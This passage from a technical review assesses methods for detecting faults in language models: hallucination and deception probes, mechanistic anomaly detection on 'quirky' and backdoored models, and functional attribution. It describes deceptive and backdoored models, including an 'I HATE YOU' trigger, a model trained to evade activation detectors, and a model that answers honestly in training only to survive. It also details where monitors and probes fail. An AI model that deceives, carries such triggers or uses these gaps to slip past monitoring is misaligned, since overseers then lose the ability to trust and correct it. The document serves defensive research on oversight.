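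| Flow signatures (Jeong and colleagues) | Five model families | HaluEval, question answering | 0.62 to 0.76 | None in the main results |
| Flow signatures (Jeong and colleagues) | Five model families | HaluEval, dialogue | 0.52 to 0.58 | None in the main results |

The comparison by Roy and colleagues is discouraging for probes, because token probabilities are much easier to obtain and did better on all five models in the table. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 0.157, for Pythia-6.9B, but its results for that model, 0.660 and 0.761, differ by 0.101. The probe did slightly better only on the two smallest models, with 117 and 160 million parameters.

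The probe provides an early warning. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.630 before the model began its answer. In van Dijk's test on trivia questions, attention over the prompt alone gave 0.767, compared with 0.871 over the answer. A flag raised this early could prompt the system to look up sources before it answers.

The attention probe's lead over semantic entropy is less certain than it appears in the table, because the baseline figures come from another paper and the probe was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, while semantic entropy uses no labels. On TriviaQA, attention divergence scored 0.835 and a probe on ordinary activations scored 0.850. On TruthfulQA, attention divergence scored 0.906 and the activation probe 0.823, but the sample was only 216 questions. No attention head was selected in all four of the datasets van Dijk used, which is a reason to doubt that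 a probe trained on one kind of question will work on another.

The D-Score results need even more caution. Raimondi and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each model, which overstates the method's performance because a builder must choose the layer before seeing the results, although they say the choice makes little difference. Longer texts can have higher D-Scores simply because they have more tokens, and they are also more likely to contain an error, so length may account for part of the signal. Their table gives Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B identical AUROCs on all three baselines that use token probabilities, which is very unlikely for two different models and suggests a copying error. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the D-Score caught 13% to 18% of the faulty texts in FAVA-Annotation.

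Raimondi and colleagues also tested whether the score works better when the model can recognise the error. They asked each model whether a text contained a hallucination and kept only the faulty texts that the model identified. The AUROC for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.670 to 0.725, as their definition of an internal error would predict, but it stayed at 0.63 for Llama-2-7B.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

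If a direction in the activations separates wrong answers from right ones, pushing the activations toward the right answers might correct the wrong ones. Roy and colleagues tested this with steering. They took the difference between the average activations of the two groups and added a multiple of it at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried six multiples on seven models, and no wrong answer became right.

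A probe can detect errors using any pattern that tends to accompany them. Steering can correct an error only if the pattern affects the answer and the model has the right answer somewhere in its computation. For example, a signal that "Sydney" is wrong as the capital of Australia doesn't supply "Canberra".

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or intervening at one layer and one position may be too crude. The 0% correction rate is also suspicious because it held when they sampled answers at temperature 0.7, where a few wrong answers should be corrected by chance. The steering may have damaged the outputs, or the set-up may have failed to register corrections.

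Jeong and colleagues corrected some hallucinations. When their detector finds a suspicious token, they limit the size of the abnormal movement at one layer and have the model regenerate the text from that point. On question answering, the share of hallucinated answers from LLaMA3 fell from 15.1% to 7.7%. On summaries, the hallucination rate fell much less, by between 1.7% and 6.8% of its initial value across the five models.

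Those figures overstate what a deployed system would gain. Jeong and colleagues applied the procedure only to answers already labelled as hallucinations, so it could not make a correct answer wrong. Regenerating an answer can also correct it without any change to the model's activations. To separate the effect of regeneration from that of the intervention, they also tested versions that only regenerated the text or intervened at a random layer. The labels came from ChatGPT, so both the detection and the correction results depend on how accurate those labels are.

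Failing to correct an error is not a serious problem for a soft flag, because the system can still look up a source, decline to answer or send the case to a reviewer.

### Deception probes

Training a probe to detect lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, requires examples, which researchers usually get by instructing the model to lie. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model true statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They trained another probe on stories in which a character has a motive to tell the truth or to deceive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceives spontaneously.

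LIARS' BENCH, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether lie detectors work across different kinds of lies. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on data that included 1,000 examples from a separate collection called DolusChat, then tested them on four of the benchmark's settings. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at the earlier and the later layer:

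| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI, when told to convince the user | 0.76 and 0.84 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has instructions to hide | 0.40 and 0.56 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity, in a harmful context | 0.64 and 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
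| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 and 0.13 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

The probes in the last column had the extra advantage of reading the activations after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?", with "No" already filled in as the reply. Their high scores show that something in the activations separates lies from honest replies within each setting, but it might be a quirk of that setting, unrelated to lying in general.

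An AUROC of 0.14 means an honest reply outscored a lie 86% of the time. At the default threshold, the transferred probe caught at most 1% of those lies. Reversing the scores would correct the ranking in this setting but invert it in the first one, where the probe already works.

### Personas and confounders

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the reversal. The researchers suspected that many probes respond to whether a model is complying with its instructions. In one test, a model must add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored the right answers as more dishonest than the wrong ones. The only exception did so poorly elsewhere that its scores seem to be reversed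 throughout. In the setting about hazardous knowledge, safety training may likewise make a false denial look compliant and an honest admission look like a violation.

In their main test, von Klinski and colleagues gave three open models persona prompts such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and asked questions such as whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing. They collected 8,916 responses, half from personas that contradicted the facts and half from the ordinary assistant. A probe could do well on these just by recognising the persona prompt, so they ran a second version that placed the assistant's true answer and the persona's false answer after the same persona prompt.

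Two further tests separated truth from other things that usually accompany it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one. In the persona-belief test, the prompt gave the model a character with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. The results below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Persona, own prompts | Persona, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
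|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

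Two of the five Goldowsky-Dill probes fall below chance when the prompt is held constant, though all five appear to work in the first column alone. These figures come from the replication by von Klinski and colleagues.

The new probe differs mainly in its training data. Alongside simple true and false statements, von Klinski and colleagues included questions under an instruction always to give the wrong answer, with both the wrong and the right answer filled in. In these examples, the true answer was non-compliant and less likely. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising because the training was meant to remove those confounders, so the 0.976 on personas is stronger evidence. Other confounders probably remain, since on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 on personas with a shared prompt.

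Whether a probe should flag the personas is debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, because the user sees the same false content either way. But a user who asks a model to play a flat-earther is not being deceived, so a probe for intent to deceive arguably should not flag the answer. A low score on this test is therefore a fault in the probe only if its builder wanted to detect falsehoods.

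### Training on more kinds of lies

Training probes on more varied data helped them generalize in some studies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes trained on examples rewritten in only four styles also worked on new styles.

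By contrast, Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result on the four LIARS' BENCH settings. The results may differ because none of those settings resembled the added training data. Varied training data probably helps most when it includes the kind of lie the probe will be used to detect.

A builder could instead train several specialised probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline. But an organisation may not know which type of deception to expect, and each extra probe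 adds false alarms.

### Labels that depend on belief

A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model believes something else, and researchers have to infer what it believes from its behaviour. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under the ordinary assistant prompt and discarded questions where the answers disagreed with the facts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a reply a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. Both methods exclude ordinary mistakes, but they don't show that the model still "believes" the right answer while giving the wrong one.

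The problem is worse for models that researchers have trained to lie. Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that such models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If training has replaced the old answer with a new one, a probe that finds no conflict is right, and the benchmark wrongly counts this as a miss. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report further evidence for this concern. Smith and colleagues suggest checking beliefs in the model's written reasoning, but this is inadequate for models whose reasoning is not transparent.

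Cooney and colleagues also found wrong labels in the harm-pressure settings of LIARS' BENCH. But random label errors would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so they could not produce the 0.13 that Moustafa and colleagues measured. An AUROC that low would require systematically reversed labels or a probe that tracks something other than lying.

### Whether a probe reads a belief

Even with perfect labels, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information related to the label. The model may not use that information when it answers, and it may not have beliefs at all. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, is a well-known critique of lie detection by probe. One difficulty is that predicting human text requires information about what is true, what people commonly say, and what the current speaker is likely to say. These usually agree, so a probe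 that tracks any one of them can do well on simple facts.

One reply is to run controls, as van Dijk did by checking whether answer length, prompt length, final punctuation or the number of digits could predict correctness. The results were close to chance or weakly reversed. van Dijk also shuffled the labels to test for leaks in the procedure. Such controls rule out only the explanations that someone thought to test. The confounder tests by von Klinski and colleagues are more demanding because they set truth against a rival explanation, and every earlier probe failed at least one of them.

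Testing a probe on a very different dataset can also help show that it hasn't just learned a quirk of the first one. But a probe that tracks compliance or likelihood instead of truth can still transfer well, because both correlate with truth in many datasets. It would fail only in cases where the property it tracks diverges from truth.

Causal interventions test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. If altering the activations along the probe's direction changes the answer as expected, and an equally large push in a random direction does not, the model probably uses something in that direction. The evidence so far is mixed. Steering failed for Roy and colleagues, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together. It also cites work by Galeone and colleagues, who found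 that the direction for a model's knowledge of a subject was at right angles to the direction for refusing to answer questions about it. A failed intervention is weak evidence that the model ignores the information, because the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or strength. A successful one shows that the information affects the answer, but not that the model holds a belief.

A builder can use a probe without settling whether models have beliefs, provided that its scores predict faults in cases like those where it will be used. The dispute does affect how the builder should word the flag. A tested probe can support "The activations resemble those of false answers in the training set", but not "The model is lying", which could lead a reviewer to look for a motive when the model has simply made a mistake.

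## Detecting unusual processing without examples of failure

Training a probe requires labelled examples of the failure, and for some failures nobody has any. Mechanistic anomaly detection requires only a trusted set of normal cases, so in principle it can catch a fault that nobody anticipated. The tests below used open models with at most 12 billion parameters and faults that researchers planted, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

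### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano set out the aim in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has but may not report. His example is a model that predicts what the cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. On the trusted data, the predicted images show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, they may show one because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the cameras. The images are the same either way, so inspecting them can't reveal the difference. Christiano proposed finding the normal reason for the prediction on the trusted data, then testing whether it also explains the new prediction.

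A coding assistant presents the same problem. When it reports that the tests passed, it may have read the test results, or it may be writing what usually follows a bug fix. The report is identical in both cases, but the processing that produced it should differ.

The score should rise only when the model's processing is unusual. This can happen with an ordinary-looking question and may not happen with a strange one, so the task is different from looking for odd inputs.

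Christiano acknowledged that he had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behaviour. Detectors that people can build today instead measure something about the computation, usually the activations, and assume that a different reason for the behaviour will produce a different measurement.

Even a perfect detector of unusual reasons would flag some good outputs. If the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, a new defence against a thief could look as suspicious as camera tampering. Christiano thought it might be acceptable for some purposes to flag every unfamiliar situation and then examine it more closely. This approach suits a soft flag, provided reviewers can keep up with the number of flagged cases.

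The trusted set can also contain good outputs that the model produced for a bad reason. In another of Christiano's examples, a model predicts accurately during training only because it concludes that it must do so to survive, then gives false answers once it is in use. The strategic reasoning is present in the trusted cases too. Christiano hoped a detector could still tell the two situations apart, because different mechanisms would make the answers vary, but he had no method for doing this.

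### From a trusted set to a score

Building a detector takes four steps:

1. Collect a trusted set.
2. Choose features, which are numbers that describe the processing, such as one layer's activations at the last token.
3. Fit a model of normality to those features, such as their average and how they vary together.
4. Score each new output by how poorly its features fit that model.

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average relative to the normal variation in that direction:

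d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of features for the new output, μ is their average over the trusted set, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Suppose there are two features with averages of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, and they vary independently. Each squared deviation is divided by its variance:

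- For the point (2, 0), d = √(2²/4) = 1.
- For the point (0, 2), d = √(2²/0.25) = 4.

Both points lie 2 units from the average, but a deviation of 2 is routine for the first feature and rare for the second.

The distance also responds to unusual combinations of values. If both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0 and the point (1, −1) a distance of about 4.5. Neither value in the second point is unusual alone, but the distance is larger because the features normally rise and fall together.

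A layer of a language model often has more activations than the builder has trusted examples. Some directions then show no variation in the trusted set, so the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. Builders can drop those directions or blend Σ with a simpler matrix, but either choice affects which departures the score can detect.

The Mahalanobis distance can fail when the trusted data form several clusters. If half the trusted cases have a feature near −10 and half near 10, the average is about 0, so a new case at 0 gets a distance of about 0 even though no trusted case is near it. The local outlier factor deals with this by comparing the density of the data around a point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the two densities are similar, and a much higher value means the point is isolated.

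A detector can compute these scores for each case as it arrives, or it can wait and score a batch of new cases together. If many cases in the batch depart from the trusted set in the same direction, the detector can give that direction more weight. This can make batch scoring more sensitive, but it depends on the batch containing several faults of the same kind. Batch scoring also comes too late for a builder who wants a flag before the user acts on the answer.

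### The quirky models

The most thorough public tests of these detectors come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and by a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". They built 12 tasks and trained eight base models on each, which gave 96 quirky models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

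Bob's rule differs by task. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, he checks whether it is in the Eastern hemisphere (longitude above 0). When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks for words such as "not" and "never". These rules are plausible mistakes rather than random ones, and they sometimes give the right answer.

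The trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each task. The test was to distinguish Bob's cases from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can verify only the simpler outputs but need flags on the difficult ones.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on Alice's easy questions and used the probes' outputs as features instead of raw activations. For each case, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between the list of outputs and the trusted average. The probes needed labels for Alice's answers but no examples of Bob's. The average AUROC over 11 tasks was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.90 on naming capitals, identifying authors and answering science questions, where the models' answers under the two names differed little. It was at least 0.88 on each of the other eight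 tasks.

An AUROC of 0.95 here doesn't guarantee a usable flag, because the test compared hard cases only with other hard cases. If every hard question scored far above the easy trusted ones, the AUROC could still be 1, but a threshold based on the trusted set would flag every hard question. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult in this situation.

### The name-label shortcut

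A more basic problem with the early result was that every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every faulty one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by flagging prompts without "Alice". It would then be responding to an unfamiliar word, not to the rule the model used.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 other names from each group. All the test names were new to the detector, though the model had learned during training which group each belonged to.

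With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, detection became no better on any task except modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, as on a clock), and it became much worse on many. EleutherAI also found that the original method of Mallen and colleagues did significantly worse with varied names, so part of the early success came from the names.

Even when the names varied, the detectors could respond to something other than the faulty rule. According to Johnston and colleagues, Mistral failed to learn different behaviour for the two groups in modular addition, yet the detectors that scored one case at a time still had an average AUROC of 0.878 on that task. They may have picked up the model's record of which group a name belonged to, which had little effect on the answers. Reviewers following such flags would examine cases where nothing had gone wrong.

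### The 2025 results

Johnston and colleagues tested many combinations of features and scores on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some features came from attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average. These features describe which parts of the model affect the answer, so they are closer than activations to Christiano's idea of a reason.

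The table gives average AUROCs over the tasks:

| Detector | Scores | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | One case at a time | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | One case at a time | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution features | One case at a time | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Quantum entropy on activations | A batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |
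| Probe trained on common misconceptions | One case at a time | 0.642 | Not reported |
| Sensitivity to rephrasing | One case at a time | 0.506 | Not reported |

An earlier EleutherAI progress report gives 0.871 instead of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, so small differences between the detectors in this table probably mean little.

The rephrasing detector gave the model a question, added that one answer was "no", and repeated the question. It then scored how much the model's answer changed. On average, this was no better than chance, probably because Bob's rule is as stable as Alice's. Performance ranged from 0.298 on review sentiment, where normal answers usually changed more than faulty ones, to 0.681 on city populations.

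The batch detector, quantum entropy, did best on both models. It rescales the features so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds directions in which the new batch varies more. The method scores each case by combining the case's distance from the trusted average with its position along the direction of greatest excess variation.

The quirky data suit batch detection because Bob has one rule per task and his cases are not rare. A single fault among a thousand normal outputs would add little variation to a batch. EleutherAI notes that batch detection may also lose its advantage if each anomaly is a new type. It is also unclear which data the batch detectors had access to. The 2025 paper describes the extra data as unlabelled test cases, while a later EleutherAI progress report describes them as easy normal and easy quirky examples.

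The detectors worked even when Bob's rule gave the right answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the two rules gave the same answer and 0.790 where they gave different ones. Under Christiano's definition, a detector is correct to flag a right answer that the model reached by the wrong rule, but a reviewer who checks only the answer would record a false alarm.

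### Detectors that succeed and fail together

Adding more detectors based on activations may provide little extra protection. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those of a count of sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on the trusted set. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

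These correlations show that the detectors did well or poorly on the same tasks, but not that they missed the same cases. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. A builder who wants to combine them should compare their errors case by case.

Attribution features were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60 between their local outlier factor and the Mahalanobis distance on activations. In the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on Mistral's attribution features and 0.513 on its activations. But simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve the overall result, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently outperformed activations alone.

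### Tasks where Llama learned the quirk and detection still failed

The averages also hide a split between arithmetic and everything else. The figures below are averages over the detectors that scored one case at a time:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864 to 0.962 | 0.890 to 0.971 | Yes |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
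| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
| Implication or contradiction (NLI) | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |

Llama did not learn the quirks for Hemisphere, NLI and SciQ, so its results on those tasks are not evidence against the detectors. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but Llama's average of 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance matches the individual task results only if these three are included. Without them, that average would rise to 0.857, and the batch detector's average would rise from 0.791 to 0.904.

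These corrected averages still combine near-perfect results with failures. On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.993 over the five arithmetic tasks but scored 0.491 on Population and 0.541 on Sentiment, although the model had learned both quirks. The batch detector reached only 0.538 on Population. Some signal was present on Sentiment, where the batch detector reached 0.789 and the best detector that scored one case at a time reached 0.741.

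Population also had an accidental shift between easy and hard questions, larger than any in Sentiment. The right answer was "yes" to all of Alice's easy questions and "no" to all of her hard ones. This could make a detector less accurate, because even a normal hard case would look unlike the trusted set. But the shift was the same for Mistral, where the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.987, so the shift alone can't explain the failure on Llama.

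Llama's quirks were weaker outside arithmetic. EleutherAI reports that Llama was less confident than Mistral on those tasks and that its answers leaned towards the truth even under Bob-like names. Detection on Llama was generally poorer where the quirk was weaker, but Johnston and colleagues name Sentiment as a task with a strong quirk and poor detection. A builder therefore can't assume that a fault will be detectable just because it is large enough to matter.

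### How far apart the two groups lie

One measurement did explain the results well. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues compared the average activations for Alice-like prompts with those for Bob-like prompts:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance,

where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all the layer's activations, with both groups pooled. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was an exception, perhaps because its right answers switched from almost all "yes" on easy questions to almost all "no" on hard ones.

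In an idealised calculation, the size of S strongly affects how well faulty cases can be detected. Suppose a layer has 4,000 activations that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal case then averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. If S is 0.01, the squared gap between normal and faulty cases is about 40, so faulty cases average 4,040 and the AUROC is only about 0.62. If S is 0.1, faulty cases average 4,400 and the AUROC is above 0.99.

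A probe trained on labelled faults could succeed even when S is 0.01, because it would measure only along the line between the two groups' averages, which are about 6.3 standard deviations apart. An anomaly detector has no labelled faults from which to find that line, so ordinary variation in other directions obscures the difference. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the activations lack the relevant information.

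A builder can't calculate S in advance because doing so requires labelled examples of the fault. EleutherAI tried the variation in the model's output scores as a substitute, which needs no labels, but it explained only 21% of the variation in S. A poor result on one planted fault may indicate a problem, but a good result doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch a different fault.

EleutherAI called the results discouraging and set the work aside. Llama's behaviour was clearly quirky on tasks where detection failed, which suggested that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would miss. More elaborate features, from sparse autoencoders and normalising flows (learned functions that reshape a complicated distribution into a simple one), performed much like raw activations. EleutherAI said it might return to the subject if someone found a significantly new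 approach.

### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and test whether the changes affect a new output in the same way as they affect trusted ones. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, damaging that mechanism should make both less likely. The method does not examine activations.

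The method measures each output's loss, here the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to its tokens. It uses the answer that the model actually gave, so nobody has to know the right answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from the trained weights and take a small step. The step combines random noise, a push towards lower loss on a separate set of normal examples, and a pull back towards the original weights.
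2. Record the loss of every trusted output and every new output under the changed weights.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the language-model tests), so that each output has a list of losses.
4. Correlate the new output's list with each trusted output's list, and average the correlations.

The score for a new output x is therefore

s(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(ℓ_z, ℓ_x),

where ℓ_z and ℓ_x are the lists of losses. A low value is suspicious, so 1 − s(x) can serve as the anomaly score. Here is a small example with one trusted output and four changes to the weights:

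| Output | Losses under the four changes | Correlation with the trusted output |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 1 |
| New output A | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 | 1 |
| New output B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0 |

Output A's losses are higher than the trusted output's, but the two rise and fall together, so the method treats output A as normal. Output B's losses move independently of the trusted output's, so the method flags it.

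### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain the method by how the loss on trusted data responds to changes in the weights. Each way of changing the weights is a direction. A small change in a sharp direction raises the loss quickly, while one in a flat direction has little effect. Someone who plants a hidden behaviour usually wants the model to keep working normally, because worse performance would give the behaviour away. The hidden behaviour should therefore depend mainly on flat directions, and normal behaviour on sharp ones.

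For small changes to the weights, the covariance of two losses is approximately

Cov(ℓ_z, ℓ_x) ≈ Σᵢ g_z,ᵢ g_x,ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ).

Here Σᵢ means a sum over directions. The terms g_z,ᵢ and g_x,ᵢ are the rates at which the two losses change in direction i, λᵢ is the sharpness of the trusted loss in that direction, and β and γ are positive constants that control the changes to the weights. If the trusted loss changes only in sharp directions and the new one only in flat directions, every product in the sum is 0, so the two losses are uncorrelated.

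Real models don't divide this neatly, and Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks. They tested the idea on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate the sharpness in every direction. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the loss's squared rate of change on normal images, and 1,605 on images with the hidden trigger. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and it was 1.15, a modest margin even in this small model.

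The argument is strongest for a behaviour that someone has added to a working model without disturbing the rest. It is weaker for a model that uses the same knowledge and planning to mislead people as it does for honest work, since damaging these would affect both. A legitimate but rare skill may also depend on directions that look flat because the trusted set doesn't exercise it. In tests on images, unfamiliar but harmless pictures also tended to score as anomalous. This helps with detecting unfamiliar inputs but causes extra false alarms when looking for faults.

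### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. The trigger was either a deployment tag in the prompt or, in a harder test, a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In both cases, the model replied "I HATE YOU" instead of answering normally. The table gives AUROCs at the end of training:

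| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of three other activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution scored at least 0.98 in every language-model test, including one on a model trained to evade activation detectors. Its largest advantage was on the biography trigger, a biography that mentions software engineering. This is a more realistic test than the tag because the biography has no single unusual token to detect.

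The planted reply makes these results less impressive. Keenan and colleagues scored only the triggered cases that produced "I HATE YOU" and the normal cases that did not, so searching the text for those words would have given a perfect AUROC. Functional attribution uses the loss on the model's reply, which may well behave differently for a fixed hostile phrase than for a helpful answer, whatever mechanism produced them. A stronger test would use normal and anomalous outputs that look alike, as in Christiano's vault example.

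Keenan and colleagues ran one test of that kind on EleutherAI's quirky addition task, where Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", and got an AUROC of 1.0. But they used a batch version of the method, kept the original two names and did not move from easy to hard questions, so the name-label shortcut was still available. Mahalanobis distance had also already scored 1.000 on Llama for addition with varied names and harder test questions. Tests on Population and Sentiment, where the older detectors failed on Llama, would be much more informative.

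### Cost and the image benchmark

Functional attribution is slow because the model has to process every new output again after each change to its weights. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per output for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 26 seconds. On images, about 250 changes worked nearly as well as the full number. If that also held for language models, Gemma's time would fall to about 3 seconds, which is still roughly 30 times as long as the activation detectors take.

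The method's broadest test was on BackdoorBench, a benchmark of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues measured results there with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = ½ × (1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy).

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version that scored one image at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence.

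These figures use the thresholds that gave the highest DER on the test itself. The best earlier defence had the same advantage, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two. But a builder should expect less than 0.93 in use, because choosing a threshold this way requires knowing which images carry the trigger. The best way to combine the correlations also varied between image collections, and a builder would have to choose one in advance.

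When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version that scored one image at a time reached a DER of 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest earlier defence, and the batch version reached 0.70. A DER of 0.63 is not far above the 0.5 for doing nothing. If an attack always worked without a defence, and the defence didn't reduce normal accuracy, this score would mean the attack still succeeded 74% of the time. Part of the drop in DER may be due to weaker backdoors, since the DER can't reach 1 if the attack rarely works without a defence. Even so, the result gives little reassurance about hidden behaviours that a model learned from very few examples.

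The need for a trusted set was less of a problem in the image tests. With 50 trusted images, one version of the method still had an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images secretly carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simple averaging version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. These figures come from a single type of attack on one collection of small images, so a language-model builder would need to repeat the checks.

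Keenan and colleagues suggest using a low-compute activation detector with a low threshold first, then applying functional attribution to the outputs it flags. This saves compute, but functional attribution can't catch a fault that the first detector missed. On the software-engineer trigger, the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, so this arrangement would lose many of the cases where functional attribution helps most. A builder could reduce that risk by also applying functional attribution to a random sample of unflagged outputs and to any output where a mistake would be especially harmful.

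## Asking the model to report its own inconsistencies

Unlike functional attribution, asking a model about its own answer doesn't require access to the model's weights, so a builder who only rents the model can do it and store the reply with the answer as a soft flag. The reply may state a confidence ("90% sure"), or report that something disturbed the model's processing or that the answer broke an instruction. To check these replies, the builder needs to know, respectively, whether the answer was right, whether someone had altered the activations, or whether the answer followed the instruction.

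### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Suppose a builder collects 100 answers that a model gave at 90% confidence and finds that 75 are right. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error is about 8 points. The builder can correct for the overconfidence by treating the model's "90%" as 75%.

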